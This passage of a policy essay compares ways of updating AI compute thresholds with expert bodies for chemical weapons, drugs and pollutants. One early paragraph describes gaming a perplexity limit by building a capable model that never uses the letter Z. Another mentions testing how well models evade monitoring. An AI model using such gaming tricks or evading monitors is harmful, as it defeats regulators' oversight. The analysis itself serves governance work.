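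Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it, because loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and does not affect pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's evidence. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, which had much more training in reasoning. These gaps are too large to ignore, although the comparison is rough because the companies' test data and evaluation settings differed.

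Progress at OpenAI also shows that loss and capability can improve at different rates. Radar Digital reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while measures of capability did not speed up to match. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That acceleration seems to have come from these methods, so a limit on pretraining alone would probably have missed part of it.

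Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four that he named, including an "unknown floor". Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how far it can fall or what a model near the floor could do. The three also describe how a company could game a limit by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would give no probability to any word containing a Z, so its measured perplexity on ordinary text would be very high, keeping it well on the permitted side of the limit. They still thought a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and could imagine using it as part of a larger system.

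Anthropic's alternative combines independent evaluators inside the companies with tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does. This would be harder to game, but an updating body would have to revisit several judgements instead of one number. Developers would also know less before training begins, and California's department is required to value that advance knowledge.

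### Panels that assess the science

The two main international scientific assessments of AI have no power over any of these thresholds. The UN General Assembly created one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals and produce a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may set up working groups and assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but their mandate excludes military uses. They published a preliminary report in July 2026, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Governments can discuss the panel's findings at the Dialogue, but the panel cannot set a threshold or require a company to hand over data.

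The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Experts from universities, think tanks and AI safety groups write it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but they make no policy recommendations. They can publish shorter updates when the field moves quickly, as they did twice in late 2025.

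This restraint helps governments that disagree about regulation to support the same assessment. It also lets scientists describe how quickly algorithms are improving without having to say whether 10^25 or 10^26 is still the right threshold. California's department can use both reports as scientific literature for its first review, but it will have to work out the threshold itself.

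## What could a body that updates AI thresholds copy from the OPCW, and what should it change?

The lawmakers and companies that set AI thresholds could copy much of how the OPCW takes scientific advice, but not its pace. They would also need to connect the advice to a decision, which the OPCW's system failed to do with the Novichoks.

### Which parts carry over

The standing board is the easiest part to copy. Scientists who sit as individuals can tell governments things that their employers might not, and a permanent board can check new advice against its earlier advice. But an AI board would need at least one member who had recently trained a large model, or it would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how they do it. People with that experience often own shares in the companies or hope to work for them again. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so six years on the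 board would probably be too long.

The OPCW's temporary expert groups are worth copying if they are given narrow questions. Its AI group reported in March 2026, 22 months after the Scientific Advisory Board had recommended setting it up. The board's 2018 review of new nerve agents had a much narrower brief and took two months. A body that updates AI thresholds could use similarly narrow reviews to check, for example, whether a new training technique has made a threshold obsolete, and leave broad surveys to a yearly report.

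A fixed review date keeps advice coming even when nobody in government is interested, but it doesn't produce decisions. The last two review conferences each received a report from the board, but neither agreed on a final document. Whoever decides on an AI threshold should be able to do so without waiting for a large meeting to agree on everything else.

The OPCW's public reports and formal replies are worth copying. But the replies come from the Director-General, who cannot change the schedules, and the governments that can change them don't have to answer the board. For an AI threshold, the reply should come from whoever can change it, which is the European Commission in the EU and the legislature in California.

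The general purpose criterion is the most valuable part of the Convention's design and the hardest to transfer to AI. An out-of-date schedule weakens inspections but leaves the ban intact, whereas the frontier AI laws of California and New York have no wider rule to back up their compute thresholds. A comparable rule for AI might forbid developers from releasing a model that they know, or ought to know, would seriously help someone planning mass killing, however little compute it used.

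Such a rule would need a standard of reasonable care, because the Convention's test depends on what the holder of a chemical intends, and the developer of a dangerous model usually has peaceful intentions. Small companies would struggle to know in advance what reasonable care required. The EU has something in between, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, but it has to notice the model first.

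Article XV sets a deadline for each step of an amendment, which stops anyone from delaying a proposal indefinitely. An AI body should do the same, with much shorter deadlines.

### How fast the number would have to move

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025. Over five years, the interval between review conferences, it would fall by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776.

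| Time that passes | Fall at sixfold a year | Fall at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 270 days, the shortest route under Article XV with the usual wait for entry into force | 3.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| One year | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| 600 days, the time the joint Novichok proposal took | 19-fold | 6-fold |
| Five years | 7,776-fold | 243-fold |

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 10^26 operations because a dangerous capability takes about that much. Five years later, the same capability would need only about 1.3 × 10^22 operations at the sixfold rate, or about 4 × 10^23 at the threefold rate. Either way, the threshold would no longer serve its purpose, so the dispute over the exact rate hardly affects the case against a five-year review cycle. The rate matters more for a yearly cycle. A regulator who expected a threefold fall could set the threshold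 at a third of the operations the capability is estimated to need and be covered until the next review, but at the sixfold rate that margin would run out in a little over seven months.

The calculation assumes that the rate is steady and the same for every capability and model size, which is unlikely. It also leaves out gains that users get by running a finished model for longer or connecting it to better tools. A body using this method should publish its assumed rate and correct it as evidence comes in.

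Reviews are only part of the delay. If a body reviews a threshold once a year and a change then takes 270 days, the old threshold can rest on evidence 635 days old by the time the new one replaces it. In that time, the compute requirement falls about 23-fold, or nearly sevenfold at the slower rate. At the faster rate, quarterly reviews followed by the same 270-day procedure would limit the fall to about sixfold, as would yearly reviews with instant decisions. Quarterly reviews with a 30-day decision would limit it to 1.8-fold.

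Even with an earlier date for entry into force, Article XV's fixed 90 days for objections would alone cost a factor of nearly 1.6.

Another option is to write the rate of decline into the law, much as some governments link tax bands to inflation. At sixfold a year, the threshold would halve about every four and a half months. Developers could work out next year's number today, and experts would only need to correct the rate. But an error in the rate would compound, and an index would suit only a threshold meant to follow one dangerous capability, not one meant to single out the leading companies.

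### A drug list that changes every year

Governments already update the UN drug conventions' schedules of restricted substances much faster than the chemical weapons schedules. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a panel of independent scientists, the Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, that advises on what to add.

The process starts with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which collects reports of new drugs and data on poisonings. WHO uses UNODC's analysis to decide which drugs the committee should examine first. The committee weighs each drug's effects, toxicity, potential for dependence and medical value. WHO then sends its recommendations to the UN Secretary-General, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member governments, votes on them. Countries that have joined the conventions must apply the controls that go with a listing (Council of the EU, 2026).

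The committee met for three days in October 2025, and WHO recommended adding three drugs, according to UNODC. The commission added all three in March 2026, about 20 weeks after the meeting (WHO, 2026). It had added six substances the year before on the same kind of advice (WHO, 2025). At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in 20 weeks, and a modest safety margin could cover that.

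The 20 weeks don't include the time before the committee meets, when a drug has to spread widely enough for someone to notice it. WHO linked both opioids added in 2026 to overdose deaths. The system responds quickly to harm but isn't designed to prevent the first cases. That would make it a poor model for an AI capability that could kill thousands of people the first time somebody used it. It suits more frequent and less severe harms better, because an AI body could use incident reports to decide where to look, much as WHO uses poisonings.

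The commission's willingness to vote also helps. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network of groups that follow drug policy, argues that the end of the commission's consensus tradition has made room for more ambitious policy, though it also describes a more divided commission.

The same committee has had much more trouble with an old entry, coca leaf. Governments put the leaf under the strictest controls of the 1961 drug convention because WHO had judged in the 1950s that chewing it was harmful and addictive. WHO's first critical review of the leaf in more than 30 years has now found that traditional chewing and coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks. WHO still advised keeping the same controls, because the cocaine market is growing and producers can easily turn the leaf into cocaine. Since WHO proposed no change, the commission did not have to vote.

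TNI, a research and campaigning organisation, wants the leaf taken off the list. Its *Coca review denouement* (2026) objects that the committee changed its reasons to save the result. TNI says the committee had never before used ease of extraction as a ground for listing a plant, even when it reviewed cannabis, khat and kratom. TNI suspects that warnings from France, Peru and the United States influenced the outcome, but its statement does not show that anyone put pressure on the experts. Still, WHO's reasons mix a finding about the leaf with a judgement about how to fight the cocaine trade, and readers cannot easily tell how much each one counted.

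An AI board could avoid some of this by reporting separately on what a model can do and on whether to regulate it. It should also require a recorded decision when the advice is to leave a threshold unchanged. Otherwise an outdated threshold can stay in force for decades without any government having to defend it.

### A pollutant list with a longer review

The Stockholm Convention, which took effect in 2004 and has 186 parties, restricts pollutants that last for years, travel long distances and build up in living things. It first covered 12 of them, and in 2005 governments set up a review committee to assess others. The committee has 31 experts, whom governments nominate from all the UN's regional groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025).

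Any member government can nominate a chemical. The committee first screens it for four properties: persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and harm. It then writes a risk profile, which has to show whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough damage to call for global action. Third, it considers the possible controls, their social and economic effects, and any uses that should continue for a time. The parties then decide. Each of the committee's three stages typically takes a year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*.

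At the sixfold rate, compute requirements would fall 216-fold in those three years, so the timetable would be too slow for AI. Some chemicals have taken far longer. The committee agreed at its second yearly meeting to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, but did not recommend listing them until its twelfth.

Still, few expert bodies have had as much influence over a list. The parties have listed every pollutant the committee has recommended, 22 of them by 2023 and three more in 2025. The committee must consider any chemical that is nominated, and if its finding is positive, it sends governments a specific recommendation. It can also decide by vote, and it moved the pesticide endosulfan through all three stages by majority. For most countries, a new listing takes effect automatically after a set period.

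| | Chemical weapons schedules | UN drug schedules | Stockholm pollutant list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the science | The board, if someone asks it | WHO's expert committee | The review committee, in three stages |
| Time | 600 days from proposal to entry into force, in the one case so far | About 20 weeks from expert meeting to vote | About three years of review, often more, before governments decide |
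| Who decides | Member states, with a vote if consensus fails | The drugs commission, by vote | The parties |
| Changes | Four entries since 1997 | Nine substances in 2025 and 2026 | 25 pollutants since 2005 |

In October 2025, the committee deferred a decision on a group of brominated dioxins, which form by accident when people burn waste or process certain plastics. Its members agreed that these have all the properties of a listed pollutant but disagreed about whether they call for global controls, according to BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025). Most members wanted to proceed, but experts from China, India and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing.

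The data were thin partly because nobody sells these substances and few people have a reason to study them. The OPCW's board had a similar problem with the Novichoks in 2012. Under the Stockholm Convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal, but this rule didn't prevent the committee's deadlock. Some members wanted proof that the dioxins' long-distance travel harms people, though one participant could remember such proof for only one pollutant. The revised risk profile was on the agenda for September 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

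Governments can also weaken a listing while accepting it. In 2025 they listed all three recommended chemicals but added exemptions, most of which the committee had not known about or had judged unnecessary. A Finnish member, Timo Seppälä, said some countries had looked into their uses only after the committee had finished, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. An AI board should expect similar delays, because a company may not say it needs an exemption until a new threshold is about to affect it.

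Critics also worry that the Stockholm Convention's list is growing too fast. In 2024 Wania and McLachlan argued that many more chemicals could now qualify than countries can control. *Correspondence on "The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads"* (Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues, 2025) replied that governments should then improve their controls, since many nominations show that the treaty works. That is a good answer if each nominated chemical is a hazard, but a weaker one for a falling compute threshold, which would bring in many models that are not dangerous.

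The Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty, shows that good advice achieves little when a few governments can block it. Listing a chemical only requires exporters to get the importing country's prior consent, and does not ban it. In 2011 the treaty's experts recommended listing two formulations of the weedkiller paraquat, as *Paraquat at 63* recounts, but governments repeatedly failed to reach the necessary consensus. Some feared for their trade or saw no affordable alternative. Chrysotile asbestos, first considered in 2006, was still unlisted after the 2022 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022).

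### Still waiting for a science body

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a working group and asked it, among other things, to recommend a way of reviewing science.

The draft resembles the OPCW's system but has a faster cycle. A review group would report every year, and the five-yearly review conference would get a compilation. Experts would serve in a personal capacity, and temporary groups could study single subjects. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that negotiators settled the reporting schedule only in August 2026, after more than 50 days of formal talks over four years.

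By the end of that month they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole text. But none of it is binding until they agree on the rest, which includes old disputes over trade restrictions and the role of consensus. The last session was due to start on 7 December 2026. If that session fails, the science body will probably fail too, even though negotiators have settled most of its design.

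The experts have had less difficulty. In February 2024 IAP, a network of science academies, held a trial meeting of such a body in Trieste. It assigned AI as the test topic to 38 specialists from 32 countries, who called for continuous review of AI's effects on biology.

A national or EU science body for AI should probably never be part of a larger bargain. For an international body, that separation may be impossible, because many developing countries want help with peaceful technology in return for new controls, and the negotiators in Geneva have deliberately designed the science and assistance mechanisms to mirror each other.

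### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

A chemical's properties stay the same, but people can change an AI model after its release. They can train it further, remove its safeguards or connect it to tools its developer never tested. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it.

The drug conventions offer a partial answer, because they can cover a substance that is fairly harmless but easy to turn into a drug. Under WHO's guidance, as TNI quotes it, the test is whether the process is easy enough, and the yield high enough, to make conversion "practicable and profitable" for a clandestine manufacturer. An AI body could likewise ask how much money, skill and computing it would take to turn a released model into a dangerous one. The coca dispute is a warning that such a test could end up covering everything. Almost any open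 model becomes dangerous with enough money, skill and computing, so the body would have to set a cutoff in advance.

A second difference is that a schedule entry names the hazard itself, while a compute threshold measures something that tends to go with it, although the Convention's weight-based declaration thresholds are proxies too. A proxy is a reasonable way to choose whom to examine, but it causes trouble when a developer can treat compute below the threshold as proof that a model is safe. A power to designate individual models, like the EU's, largely removes that problem.

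Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI, whereas the missing evidence about chemical weapons is mainly in government hands. The OPCW board has asked for that evidence to be shared voluntarily, with very poor results. An AI regulator is better placed to get evidence, because a state can force a company to hand over its secrets, while the OPCW has no such power over states.

But the power to demand information doesn't help if the company doesn't have it. Car and aircraft makers told the pollutant committee that they depend on suppliers to know which chemicals are in their parts, and many suppliers reveal nothing until the law requires it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may know just as little about what that model can do. An AI body would need to question the original developer, who may be in another country.

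### What powers should the body have?

Published proposals settle only some of the choices that remain. The rest is inference from how these older bodies have fared.

A body that updates AI thresholds needs access to evidence most of all, because a board that sees only published work will stay silent, as the OPCW's board did in 2012. Kaplan has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see far more than the OPCW AI group's proposed list of signs of misuse would reveal. The board could also have a legal right to see confidential test results, training records and incident reports.

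Companies would object that leaks could expose trade secrets or show attackers which safeguards fail. Those risks are real, but secrecy agreements and secure reading rooms can reduce them, and the OPCW's board already works under such agreements. A harder objection to answer is that requiring companies to hand over test results gives them a reason to run fewer tests. The rules would therefore also have to require certain tests, which makes the scheme more expensive.

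The board should probably also be able to start a review itself. The OPCW's board couldn't do this for the Novichoks, but the EU's scientific panel can do something close to it by issuing formal alerts. Members might misuse this power to harass a company they disliked or a rival of their former employer. Requiring a third of the members to support a request would make that harder, and opening a review wouldn't commit anyone to a particular result.

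Officials who receive a recommendation could have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to accept it or publish their reasons for refusing, so that outsiders could tell a refusal from neglect. Some officials would give reasons with no substance. Legislatures are also unlikely to let an advisory board set their timetable, so in California the deadline would work better if lawmakers first gave an agency the power to change the threshold within limits. They have considered this twice and decided against it. Their caution is understandable, since the threshold determines which companies face legal duties, and voters can't remove agency officials.

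It would be safer to have exemptions expire automatically than thresholds. A threshold that lapsed after 18 months unless renewed would put more pressure on governments than a deadline, and an old number could not stay in place through neglect. But if the legislature deadlocked, there would be no threshold at all, and companies that wanted none would only have to cause delay. Under the Stockholm Convention, specific exemptions allow a listed chemical's use to continue only for a limited time. Similarly, an AI company excused from a duty would have to make its case again every year, while the duty itself stayed in force.

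Watch lists are easier to defend. The drug system's early warnings impose no controls, but they help WHO decide what to study. The pollutant committee keeps what members call a "living list" of the individual substances that fall under some of its broad entries, including ones that chemists cannot yet make. The OPCW's database also helps inspectors recognise unlisted chemicals. An AI board could keep a list of models, training methods and abilities that seem to be approaching a threshold, and update it every month without needing permission.

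Such a list should trigger only requests for information and extra testing. Even then, insurers and customers might treat a listed model as banned. That would hurt a small developer if the board was wrong, so the board would need a quick way to correct mistakes. Some entries would also help attackers choose which models to try, so part of the list would have to stay confidential.

All of these powers would give companies and governments more reason to try to capture the board. The more a threshold costs a company, the more it gains from a sympathetic board member, and governments that want to protect their leading domestic companies have the same motive. One defence is to divide the appointments among several bodies. The drugs commission is setting up a separate panel of 19 experts to help strengthen its work. According to ECOSOC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, governments on the commission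 choose ten of them, the UN Secretary-General five, the International Narcotics Control Board three and WHO one. No single body appoints the whole panel, though governments still choose more than half.

Another defence is to hear from industry without giving it a role in decisions. At the pollutant committee's 2025 meeting, 109 observers attended alongside 30 members, and representatives of carmakers, aerospace companies and device manufacturers explained their difficulties at length. An AI board could also hear from current employees of AI companies, but reserve its seats for people who have left, sold their shares and agreed not to return for a few years. These conditions would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Good pay would help, as would appointing academics who have worked as evaluators inside the companies.

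By August, negotiators on the Biological Weapons Convention had not agreed on what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events and has served on several advisory committees, thinks the damage to an expert's reputation is a serious deterrent. It may be enough for a scientist who depends on research grants, but it is less likely to deter someone with a large shareholding in an AI company. An AI board would therefore need the power to remove a member who hid a conflict and to reopen any decision that their vote decided.

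Voting rules matter as much as appointments. Under consensus, a company or government needs only one sympathetic member to block a recommendation. A two-thirds majority would make that much harder, and publishing dissents would let readers judge the minority's reasons. When a threshold loses a sixth of its value in about five weeks, a divided report on time is better than a unanimous one that comes late, even though governments may take the divided report less seriously.
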